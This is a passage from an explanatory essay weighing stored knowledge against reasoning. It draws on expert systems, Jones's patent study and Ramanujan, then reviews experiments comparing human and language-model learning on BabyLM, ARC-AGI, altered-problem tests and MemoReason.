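The last set of rules cut the number of candidates by a factor of a million, while all the earlier knowledge together had cut it by a factor of about 40. The extra measurement deserves some of the credit, since the rules are useless without it. Even so, the example suggests that having the right piece of knowledge matters more than having a lot of it.

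Dendral was one of the first expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. By the late 1980s there were thousands of such systems, and Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that most reasoned in very simple ways. For many narrow tasks, 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough for competent performance, and about doubling that number brought a program most of the way to expert level. Lenat and Feigenbaum suggested that intelligence needed no sophisticated, undiscovered method of reasoning.

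That is almost the opposite of the four-step argument, but the two sides use "knowledge" differently. Lenat and Feigenbaum counted methods, models, metaphors and rules of thumb as knowledge, along with facts, so their definition includes much of what Patel's question treats as reasoning. Their principle therefore gives no reason to expect a system with many facts and few methods to discover anything.

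They also admitted that expert systems failed badly outside their own fields. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. Their remedy was to add a few million pieces of common-sense knowledge and the ability to draw analogies with distant subjects. Lenat spent most of the next four decades on Cyc, a project to enter that common sense by hand, but it never became as flexible as the language models that later learned much of the same knowledge from text.

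### The burden of knowledge

Experiments on textbook problems can't show how much someone has to know to find something new. The economist Benjamin Jones approached this question indirectly in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008). He reasoned that if each generation of inventors adds to what is known, the next has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying longer, specialising more narrowly, or doing both and working in teams.

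Jones tested this with the 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose 35%, from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technical fields he looked at. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next. Jones also looked up inventors' dates of birth on a public website to work out how old they were at their first patent. Among those who were between 25 and 35, the average age rose by 0.66 years per decade.

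The figure for age is the least secure. Jones found birth dates for only about 56,000 of the 224,000 inventors he searched for, and those 56,000 were not a random sample. An inventor's first patent in the data may not be their first ever, although Jones tried to limit this problem by leaving out older people and the early years of the data. The rise is also modest, at less than seven years per century if it continued.

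Jones also compared fields, using the number of earlier patents behind each new one as a rough measure of how much there was to know. Where this number was higher, inventors worked in larger teams and specialised more, but they were no older when they made their first invention. Jones's explanation is that few people starting a career would choose a field that took ten years longer to enter if it paid no better, so where there is more to learn, each person learns a smaller part of it.

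The same trends could have other causes. Cheaper travel and communication make teams easier to run, and employers may demand more years of education than the work requires. Jones also had no direct measure of what any inventor knew. But his explanation accounts for both the narrower specialisation and the larger teams better than cheaper communication alone does. If he is right, the knowledge that goes into an invention has been growing faster than any one inventor's knowledge.

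### Ramanujan

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) is the obvious counterexample. He grew up poor, twice failed his first-year college examinations because he studied only mathematics, and made many of his discoveries alone. G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge mathematician who brought him to England in 1914, thought he had seen at most three or four good mathematics books before then.

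The most important was *A Synopsis of Elementary Results in Pure and Applied Mathematics* by George Carr, a private tutor, which Ramanujan borrowed from a college library at fifteen. Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, describes it as a summary of Carr's coaching notes, with theorems in algebra, trigonometry, calculus and geometry. Carr gave very short proofs or none. He numbered the last result 6165 but left gaps in the numbering, so the total is closer to 4,900. He also included an index to 32 periodicals, which was probably of little use to readers who didn't have them.

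Even at 200 tokens per result, the book comes to only about a million tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets 15 million times as much text. But Ramanujan also set out to establish the book's formulas for himself, and since he had almost nothing else to consult, each one was a small piece of research. This resembles reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in that he had the answer and had to find a way to reach it. He probably learned much more from about ten years of this work than from reading the book.

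Ramanujan filled notebooks with his results. Berndt (1985), in *Ramanujan's Notebooks*, proves or traces 759 results from the first nine chapters of one notebook alone. Ramanujan worked out the theory of what are now called Bell numbers, which count the ways of dividing a set into groups, more than 20 years before other mathematicians published it. He also rediscovered most of the classical theory of hypergeometric series, a large family of infinite sums, and added to it.

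Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India rediscovered results already known in Europe. Berndt, who spent some twenty years editing Ramanujan's notebooks, thinks that figure is too high for the notebooks. In an interview with Rao (2001), *Prof. Bruce C. Berndt*, he put the total number of results at 3,254, but said another person might count 3,000 or 3,500, depending on how they treated examples. Nobody knows exactly what share was new, but a mathematician with a good library would have wasted much less effort on known results.

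Ramanujan also made mistakes because of what he didn't know. He worked out for himself roughly how many prime numbers there are below any large number, as only a few great mathematicians had done before him. He then gave more precise formulas, which he believed were far more accurate than they are. The errors in such formulas depend on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, and the important zeros are complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Carr's book contained nothing on functions of complex numbers, and Ramanujan never learned the theory. Hardy wrote that Ramanujan's theory of primes was what would be true if those zeros did not exist, and called it Ramanujan's one great failure.

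Hardy and Berndt disagree about whether more education would have helped Ramanujan. Hardy had once written that with more training Ramanujan might have become an ordinary professor and lost some of his originality. By 1936 he thought this "ridiculous sentimentalism", and said the years without teaching had done irreparable damage. Berndt's view is closer to Hardy's earlier one. Ramanujan often manipulated infinite sums in ways that a trained mathematician would have rejected, and he wrote down beautiful and correct formulas that he had not really proved. In one case, his argument doesn't work for any of the examples he gives, but the theorem is deep and useful. Berndt thinks a Ramanujan who had insisted on proper proofs would have produced far fewer theorems.

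That gives some support to the idea that knowledge can hinder research, though Berndt is referring to a standard of rigour more than a stock of facts. His examples also show how much a little knowledge can add. Ramanujan used sums that have no finite value to find a set of results about relatives of the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. A single concept he did not have, analytic continuation, is enough to turn his arguments into real proofs.

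Ramanujan remembered a great deal. A schoolfellow recalled that he could recite digits of π and full lists of Sanskrit roots. When Hardy visited him after riding in a taxi numbered 1729 and called the number dull, Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (12³ + 1³ and 10³ + 9³). He may have remembered this, since he had already studied equations between sums of cubes, although people often tell the story as an example of instant calculation.

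Ramanujan's case would prove little even if he had known less. We know about him because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who read as little and discovered nothing. Carr's pupils learned the same theorems without making comparable discoveries. According to a story that Berndt repeats, Hardy once rated mathematicians for pure talent out of 100, and gave Ramanujan 100 and himself 25. Hardy needed a normal education, and most researchers are presumably more like Hardy than Ramanujan.

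### Borrowed knowledge

Ramanujan also stopped working alone once he could collaborate. One of the results he sent Hardy, a false statement about the coefficients of an infinite series, led to all their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. Hardy supplied knowledge that Ramanujan lacked. For example, one of Ramanujan's papers mentions the theory of residues, a standard part of complex analysis, and Hardy thought he had probably added the mention himself.

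Berndt's editing depended on other people's knowledge in the same way. He told Rao that he could not have finished some chapters without notes left by two earlier editors, and that he often called an expert when he was stuck. Jones gives an example from industry. Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin, perhaps the only person in the world who did, joined them.

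A result can therefore draw on much more knowledge than its author remembers. A mathematician can look up an inequality in a book or reread a forgotten proof. This weakens the first step of the four-step argument, because it is unfair to compare a researcher who has a library and colleagues with a model that has to answer from its parameters. Looking things up doesn't replace memory altogether, though, because a researcher has to know or suspect that a useful theorem exists before looking for it, and has to understand enough to recognise it.

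### Whether a poor memory helps

Another defence of the first step is that people generalise well because their memories are poor. Karpathy has suggested something like this, and the idea is older in the study of language. Children usually end up speaking a language better than people who start as adults, although adults have better memories. Newport discusses this contrast in *Statistical language learning*. In 1990 she proposed that children's weaker memories are part of the reason, a hypothesis known as "less is more".

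Suppose a word has three parts and its meaning has three components. An adult who remembers all of it has to consider that any combination of parts might express any combination of components. There are seven ways to choose one or more of three things, so the adult has 7 × 7 = 49 possibilities to consider. A child who catches only one part and one component has just one. The child will often be wrong, but over many examples the correct pairs should come up more often than the others.

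Jeffrey Elman seemed to confirm this with a small neural network. Elman (1993) trained it to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language, some of which had clauses inside other clauses. The network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the beginning, but succeeded when it was trained only on simple sentences at first. It also succeeded with the full range if Elman wiped its memory of the sentence every three or four words at the start of training and gradually lengthened the interval. However, he also described cases where a network trained on only part of the data learned the wrong rule and never corrected it.

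Later simulations contradicted the main result. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, trained similar networks and found that the networks could learn from the full range of sentences without early limits. They also made the artificial language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. With these restrictions, starting with simple sentences or a limited memory made learning worse. Experiments with people learning invented languages have had mixed results.

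Brooks and Kempe (2019) reviewed the research in *More Is More in Language Learning* and found little or no evidence that a limited memory helps. Children with better memories tend to learn language better, and poor memory often accompanies language disorders. The models of Morris and colleagues are better evidence that a limit can help a learner, because they began to generalise only when their capacity ran out. But those models were small networks with no mechanism for selecting what to keep.

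Brooks and Kempe think that having less previous knowledge may help children learn a language. Someone who already speaks English tends to hear a new language through English, and a child has no such habit to overcome. Karpathy's complaint about the coding models that misread nanochat is similar. This interference from previous knowledge would affect a learner with an excellent memory just as much.

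## Experiments in which people and models learn the same task

Chess masters and physics students have practised for years before a test, and a language model has already been trained on text, so their scores on familiar material are a poor measure of how well they learn. Several research groups have tried to measure learning ability separately from earlier learning by giving people and machines the same new material, or at least the same amount of it.

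### Language from a childhood's worth of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits a model's training data to roughly the amount of language a child gets, which *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts at about 100 million words by age 13. The 2026 rules set a main track of under 100 million words and a smaller one of under 10 million, and add a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The organisers' English collection includes transcripts of adults talking to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia.

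Entrants may put the text through the model ten times and use as much computing power as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). A model can therefore process a billion words, nine-tenths of them repeats. The organisers want to make training cheaper, but they also want models that resemble people closely enough for researchers to learn something about children from experiments on the models, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains.

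The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences with one small difference, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports these scores for a model trained under the 2026 rules for the main track:

| Test | What the model must do | Guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | prefer the grammatical sentence | 50% | 78% |
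| COMPS | know what properties things have | 50% | 58% |
| EWoK | judge what is plausible in an everyday situation | 50% | 55% |
| Entity tracking | say where things are after a series of moves | 20% | 22% |

Other models have done better on grammar. The model in *GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) scored about 86% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, close to the score of about 89% for individual people. But even this model scored only 58% on EWoK.

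Mollica and Piantadosi's estimates offer a possible explanation. In them, word meanings make up nearly all of what a speaker knows about a language, and syntax makes up very little. The models have learned syntax well but word meanings badly. A child can also learn what cups and dogs are like by handling them, which the models can't do.

The failure at entity tracking is harder to attribute to missing knowledge, because the passage contains all the information the model needs. A 13-year-old who reads that Anna moved the ball from the red box to the blue one knows where the ball is. Models trained on far more text can also do this, so the basic design of a language model doesn't rule it out. A model seems to need much more text than a child does before it can follow a simple sequence of events, though the child has also spent years watching things move.

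### Teaching people and models the same facts

BabyLM gives models about as much language as a child gets, but the language itself is different. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, Han and McClelland (2025) gave people and models the same items. They invented a ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. Learners judged whether statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", were true or false, and found out after each answer whether they were right.

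There were only eight statements to learn, two for each pair of neighbours, and each pair always appeared in the same order. The test had 40 statements covering every pair in both orders. Some reversed a learned statement, so that someone who had learned that Lincoln was better than Einstein had to judge whether Einstein was worse than Lincoln. Others required combining statements, such as inferring that Lincoln was better than Kennedy after learning that Lincoln was better than Einstein and Einstein was better than Kennedy.

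Han and McClelland recruited 72 people, who went through the eight statements 20 times. They also tested three language models with about 70 billion parameters each, two versions of Llama 3 and one model from DeepSeek. They taught the models in two ways, by fine-tuning (further training that changes the parameters) and by in-context learning (leaving all the earlier statements and answers in the prompt).

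The models with the statements in their prompt passed 90% accuracy within two repetitions. People took ten on average, and fine-tuned models took 35. Fine-tuning might have taken fewer repetitions with different settings, such as how much each example changes the parameters. The fine-tuned models also improved little for a long initial period, while people improved steadily.

By the end of training, the fine-tuned models, unlike the people, answered every learned statement correctly, but they did much worse than the people on new statements. People got 90% of the test right when the ranking placed Einstein above Elvis Presley, as one would expect, and 86% when it placed Presley higher. The fine-tuned models got 79% and 73% in the same two cases. Learners had already seen eight of the 40 test statements in training, so one who knew those and guessed the rest would score 60% on average. On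 reversed statements, the fine-tuned models did no better than chance.

In-context learning worked better than fine-tuning, but the models still did worse than people. They made more mistakes when Presley was ranked above Einstein. Their prior expectations seem to have interfered, much as Karpathy's coding models remained biased towards ordinary code.

About half of the participants said they had kept the whole ranking in mind while learning, although nobody had told them to. People who used a ranking scored roughly ten percentage points higher than those who remembered separate statements. Llama 3.1 answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put the ranking into its prompt as a single line, so it could reason from a ranking it was given but had not made one itself.

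The comparison somewhat favours people, because Han and McClelland left out of the test results the quarter of participants who failed to learn the eight statements well enough. The models were also old by the standards of 2026 and had not had the long training on checkable problems that later models get. Still, the result counts against the idea that a better memory is all a learner needs, since the fine-tuned models remembered the statements better than people did but were worse at working out what followed from them.

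### Video games with and without familiar cues

The usual complaint about early game-playing networks was that they needed millions of moves to learn what a person could learn in minutes. Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, asked how much of people's speed came from what they already knew. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids dangers and fetches a key. People finished it in under two minutes.

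The researchers then redrew the game without changing its rules. They replaced recognisable things with plain blocks, made empty space look as interesting as real objects, and gave things of the same kind different appearances. Without these familiar cues, people took over 20 minutes. Losing the general expectations that the world contains distinct objects and that similar-looking things behave alike hurt their performance more than losing the meaning of a particular picture, such as a key. In an earlier pair of games that differed only in their pictures, people took about twice as long on the unfamiliar version, while a program that learned by trial and error, with no prior expectations, did about equally well on both.

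So priors account for at least a factor of ten in this game. They may account for more, because people playing the disguised version still knew that a game has a goal and that pressing a key usually moves something. The experiment can't show how fast a person with no priors would learn, because everyone has some.

Another approach is to improve the program. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave their program about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, starting with random parameters every time. Its median score was 129%, where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional games tester who had also practised for about two hours. The program therefore beat the tester on at least half the games.

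The program learns to predict what each action will lead to, plans with those predictions, and reviews its recorded play many times. Earlier programs needed hundreds of times more play to reach similar scores, which means that much of the old gap on these games came from the learning method. People still learn faster in the first few minutes, when the program moves more or less at random, and the program is much worse than people at some games where rewards are rare. The program's design also drew on years of research that used the same games to decide which methods worked.

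Tsividis and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, gave a program something like human priors. It assumes that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that some objects pursue goals, and that rules determine what happens when objects of two kinds touch. It tries actions to discover the rules, writes its best guess at them as a small program, and uses that to plan. On 90 simple games, it learned about as quickly as people did, often within a few minutes.

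This is good evidence that priors can let a program learn as fast as people do, though the program had a lot of help. It received a list of the objects on the screen, so it didn't have to learn to detect them. Its assumptions also closely matched the games, because the researchers wrote the games in a language for describing objects and what happens when they collide.

The two programs reached roughly human scores without much factual knowledge, one by making better use of its experience and the other by working from better assumptions. Either advantage could explain how quickly people learn, and probably both do.

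### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure learning while keeping solvers' prior knowledge as equal as possible, in line with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rules depend on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects and symmetry, and don't require language or facts about the world.

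The puzzles remained hard for AI systems for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that the best entry in 2020 solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The winning score in 2024 was 53.5%. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 and took people about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The best competition entry that year scored 24%, but in 2026 four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

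Some of the progress may come from training on similar puzzles. A company can use a model to generate and solve millions of them, then train the model on the solutions. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model described the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code, although the prompt didn't include the code or the name of the test.

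#### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to seven actions, gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The private games are deliberately different from the public examples, so that practising on the examples won't help much.

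The foundation scores each level by dividing a typical person's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Finishing only the first level of a five-level game as efficiently as a person earns 6.7%, so models were either failing the introductory levels or taking far more actions than a person to finish them.

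The human baseline comes from 458 members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes every game as solvable by people, meaning that at least two people finished it. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, add up to 145 completed attempts out of 342, or 42%. The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed that level, so a score of 100% is well above what an average member of the public would get.

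By December 2026, the leading models had reached that score or come close to it, but only when they could keep their earlier reasoning:

| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score given |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other figures come from Faisal. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The other set-up keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the standard set-up,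 but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was kept.

The second set-up seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember why they made their last move while taking the test. The standard set-up is still useful for comparing different companies' models under the same conditions.

The models cost more than people on these games. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid people about $130 per session plus $5 for each game they solved, and people tried about nine games per session, so a human attempt cost less than $20. Models were cheaper on ARC-AGI-2, however. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, while people had received $5 per task plus a fee for turning up.

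ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote each game's rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Han and McClelland saw this sort of reorganisation in their best human learners but not in their models.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued in the spring that models reason well only in areas where they have enough knowledge and training with reliable feedback, while "human reasoning capability is *not* bound by domain knowledge". The claim about humans fits poorly with the finding that physics students couldn't tell which problems were alike. The claim about models now looks weaker, since they play these games very efficiently and the games require almost no knowledge of any field. Some of the improvement could still come from training on similar games built in-house, which an outsider would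 have trouble detecting.

#### Whether the puzzles favour people

People see shapes in a coloured grid, but language models have usually received the older puzzles as rows of numbers, in which two cells that touch vertically may be 30 positions apart. A model's low score might therefore reflect difficulty perceiving the shapes more than poor reasoning.

In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu and colleagues (2025) treated the puzzles as pictures and used a small image-processing network whose design builds in some assumptions about two-dimensional space. They trained it from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, with no text, then trained it further on the examples in each test puzzle. It solved 60.4% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC, close to the human average, which *H-ARC* (2024) put at about 64%.

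In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got a similar kind of result for less money by training a small network for an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles. The network also had the grid's layout built in. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, so good assumptions about space help a lot on the simpler puzzles but much less on those that need several steps of reasoning.

The objection therefore explains part of the models' early difficulty but applies less to ARC-AGI-3. On one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% unaided and 97.1% with software that Duke University researchers had designed for such games, so it could read the grids well enough. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. If the format still puts models at a disadvantage, their recent scores are more impressive.

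### Learning from a prompt and learning in the parameters

Models need few examples to learn something from a prompt, but many repetitions to learn it by updating their parameters. Most of the disagreement about whether models learn quickly comes from treating these two processes as one.

The ARC systems that train on each test puzzle are partial exceptions, because they change their parameters using only a handful of original examples. But they usually turn these into many more by rotating the grids or swapping the colours, and they train on them repeatedly. They also learn one narrow rule that they can discard afterwards, while a general-purpose model has to add something new without damaging what it has already learned.

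The fair comparison for a person learning an unfamiliar task in a single sitting is a model learning it from the prompt. During the session, participants in the ranking experiment drew on a lifetime of learning, which corresponds to the model's original training. Compared this way, current models need no more examples than people do, and sometimes fewer. This counts against the view that models only repeat what they have stored, because the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game were not in the model's parameters when it began to play.

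The match is imperfect because a model with everything in its prompt can refer back to it, while people must put most of what they learn into longer-term memory, even within an hour. Han and McClelland suggest that a better model of a human learner would combine in-context learning with a separate store of memories that it can search and revise.

Some of the best game-playing systems now work roughly like that. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions. It records confirmed rules, failed guesses and useful code in files, which it can consult after the earlier text has dropped out of its prompt. The system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card and without training its parameters on the test games.

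When knowledge has to last, the fair comparison is between human learning and learning in a model's parameters, and people are still far ahead. A million-token prompt can hold about three weeks of what a person hears and reads, at 2,000 words an hour. That might be enough for one research problem, but not for the years of study that came before it.

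## Tests that alter problems so that remembered answers do not help

Inventing a new game can keep a model from relying on what it remembers, but altering an existing problem takes less work. Researchers change the details that the model could have memorised and keep the reasoning the same. If the score falls, part of the original score may have come from memory.

Addition in base 9 is a simple example. There is no digit 9, so one carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 46, one first adds 7 and 6. That makes thirteen, which is one nine with four left over, so one writes 4 and carries 1. Then 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, and the answer is 74. In ordinary arithmetic it would be 73, and a model that gives 73 in base 9 is probably relying on the base-10 sums common in its training data.

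In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on base-9 addition and ten other altered tasks, such as chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models did much worse than on the usual versions, but generally better than chance. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper from Apple, turned 100 school word problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Most models' scores fell, although GPT-4o's hardly changed. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't lowered scores far more.

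Also in 2024, Xie and colleagues used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver must work out which. After further training on a set of these puzzles, models could solve them but often failed if a single statement changed, which is a sign of memorisation. The same training also made them better at puzzles they had never seen. Models can therefore memorise and learn to reason at the same time, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

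### Why a lower score is hard to interpret

The simplest explanation for a drop is contamination. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible case in the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was easier, but models did worse. There had been more time for the 2024 questions to get into training data. Each year's exam has only 30 questions, so chance may explain some of the difference.

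In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 2, a model with 13 billion parameters. Anyone can search its training text, whereas outsiders can only guess what most models were trained on. The researchers made school word problems more unusual by lengthening the numbers, turning whole numbers into decimals or writing everything in base 2, and the model's score fell from 82% to 26%. In many of the wrong steps, it had chosen tokens that often followed the preceding few words in its training text. In a counting problem, for example, it wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5" times, a common phrase but the wrong number.

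This shows that familiar phrases can cause a model to make mistakes, but it can't explain the whole drop. The method assigns each error to whichever of three kinds of memory is most strongly linked to it, so it can't show that an error had some other cause. The altered problems were also harder. Multiplying 300 by 1,012 takes many more steps in base 2 than in base 10, and a person would make more mistakes too.

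People do worse on unfamiliar versions of a problem even when it hasn't been made longer. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show A, B, 2 and 3, and the solver must choose which to turn over to check the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is A and 2. In 1982, Griggs and Cox found that none of their participants solved an abstract version like this, but nearly three-quarters succeeded when the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Psychologists disagree about how much of the difference comes from familiarity, but nobody concluded that the participants could not reason.

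So a drop in score alone doesn't show that a model can't reason. The score on the altered problems is more informative, because a model that does far better than guessing on problems whose answers it can't have stored must be doing something other than recalling them.

Some tests go further and make the remembered answer wrong. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 158 questions that resemble familiar puzzles but contain a small change. One seems to come from the riddle that asks how many corners a square has after one is cut off (five). The changed version removes a side instead, and its official answer is four, but models tended to say five. Ten reasoning models from early 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28% correct. Even with a worked solution that had the answer blanked out, five of them got only 58% right.

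This supports Karpathy's complaint that memory sometimes misleads models, but it misleads people too. Most people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah's ark. The question about the square is also ambiguous, at least in English, since someone who rubs out a side could count two corners.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

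Researchers can also alter a problem by making its solution longer while keeping the rules the same. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, does this with four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. The other three puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat.

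Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary models that lacked this training, such as DeepSeek-V3. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero for both kinds on larger ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, these models began to write less, although they were well below the token limit. Giving them a method for solving the puzzle did not help. The team concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

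*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which the model Claude Opus wrote, was the best-known reply. It identified a clear mistake in the river puzzle. Six or more pairs can't all get across if the boat holds only three people, yet the Apple team had counted every failure to solve these cases against the models.

Lawsen's point about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 15 disks takes more than 300,000 tokens, about five times the limit. But most models failed before nine disks, which take 511 moves and about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. In one replication, a model's output gave the pattern, followed by a note that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

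Small errors could also produce a collapse without any decision to stop. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability 0.999 and never corrects a mistake. It would finish five disks (31 moves, or 310 tokens) 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time, and nine disks less than 1% of the time. Its accuracy would fall sharply even though its grasp of the method hadn't changed. This can't be the full explanation either, because models that made more than 100 correct moves with the disks could fail at other puzzles with much shorter solutions. Lawsen argues that each move in those puzzles involves a harder choice, which would be a limit on reasoning, though not the one the Apple team described.

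When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran only a few trials. The models may have remembered the program, which appears in many textbooks, so their answers show that they knew a method but not that they could have devised one. The Apple team had chosen puzzles partly to avoid contamination, and the Tower of Hanoi was a poor choice for that purpose.

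The Apple results still show that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long solutions. Recent scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest this weakness has shrunk, since its games also require long sequences of good moves.

### Real and invented documents

Changing the numbers in a school problem is unlikely to make it difficult for a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. A better test for recent models is to ask questions about a text with invented details. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as Toyota and the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article with fictitious people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. The new details had to be related to each other in the same way as the old ones. For example, if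 an article said that 9 injured and 5 dead made 14 casualties, the new figures also had to add up. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them, correcting nearly half the questions and answers.

Some questions required only finding a fact, while others required arithmetic, working with dates, or another kind of inference. For example, one question was how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor, which the document puts in 1938, and the formation of its Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. A third of the questions had no answer in the document, and the model was supposed to say so. Another third had the same answer in the real and invented versions.

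| Model | Real documents | Invented documents | Drop (points) | Errors on reasoning questions that gave the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | 3.1 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.1% | 86.3% | 2.7 | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 | 1.1% |
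| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 | 1.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | 2.8 | 2.5% |

These scores are strong evidence against the idea that models can't reason and only appear to because of what they know. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 92% of the questions right when the documents described things that don't exist, where stored facts about the real subjects would rarely have helped. The models still needed stored methods, such as how to subtract dates, and most of the questions required only a step or two.

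Familiarity helped more than the table shows, because the table includes the questions with no answer and those whose answer stayed the same. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, the nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. On the subset that required inference other than arithmetic or dates, they lost between 7 and 16.

Models recalling the real answer instead of reasoning probably explains little of the drop, because only 1 to 3% of their mistakes on the invented documents matched the real answer. The rate was about the same for the four models that Tighidet and colleagues tested on documents that kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers. In a separate check on one of the OLMo models, the drop was no larger for documents whose names appeared more often in its training data.

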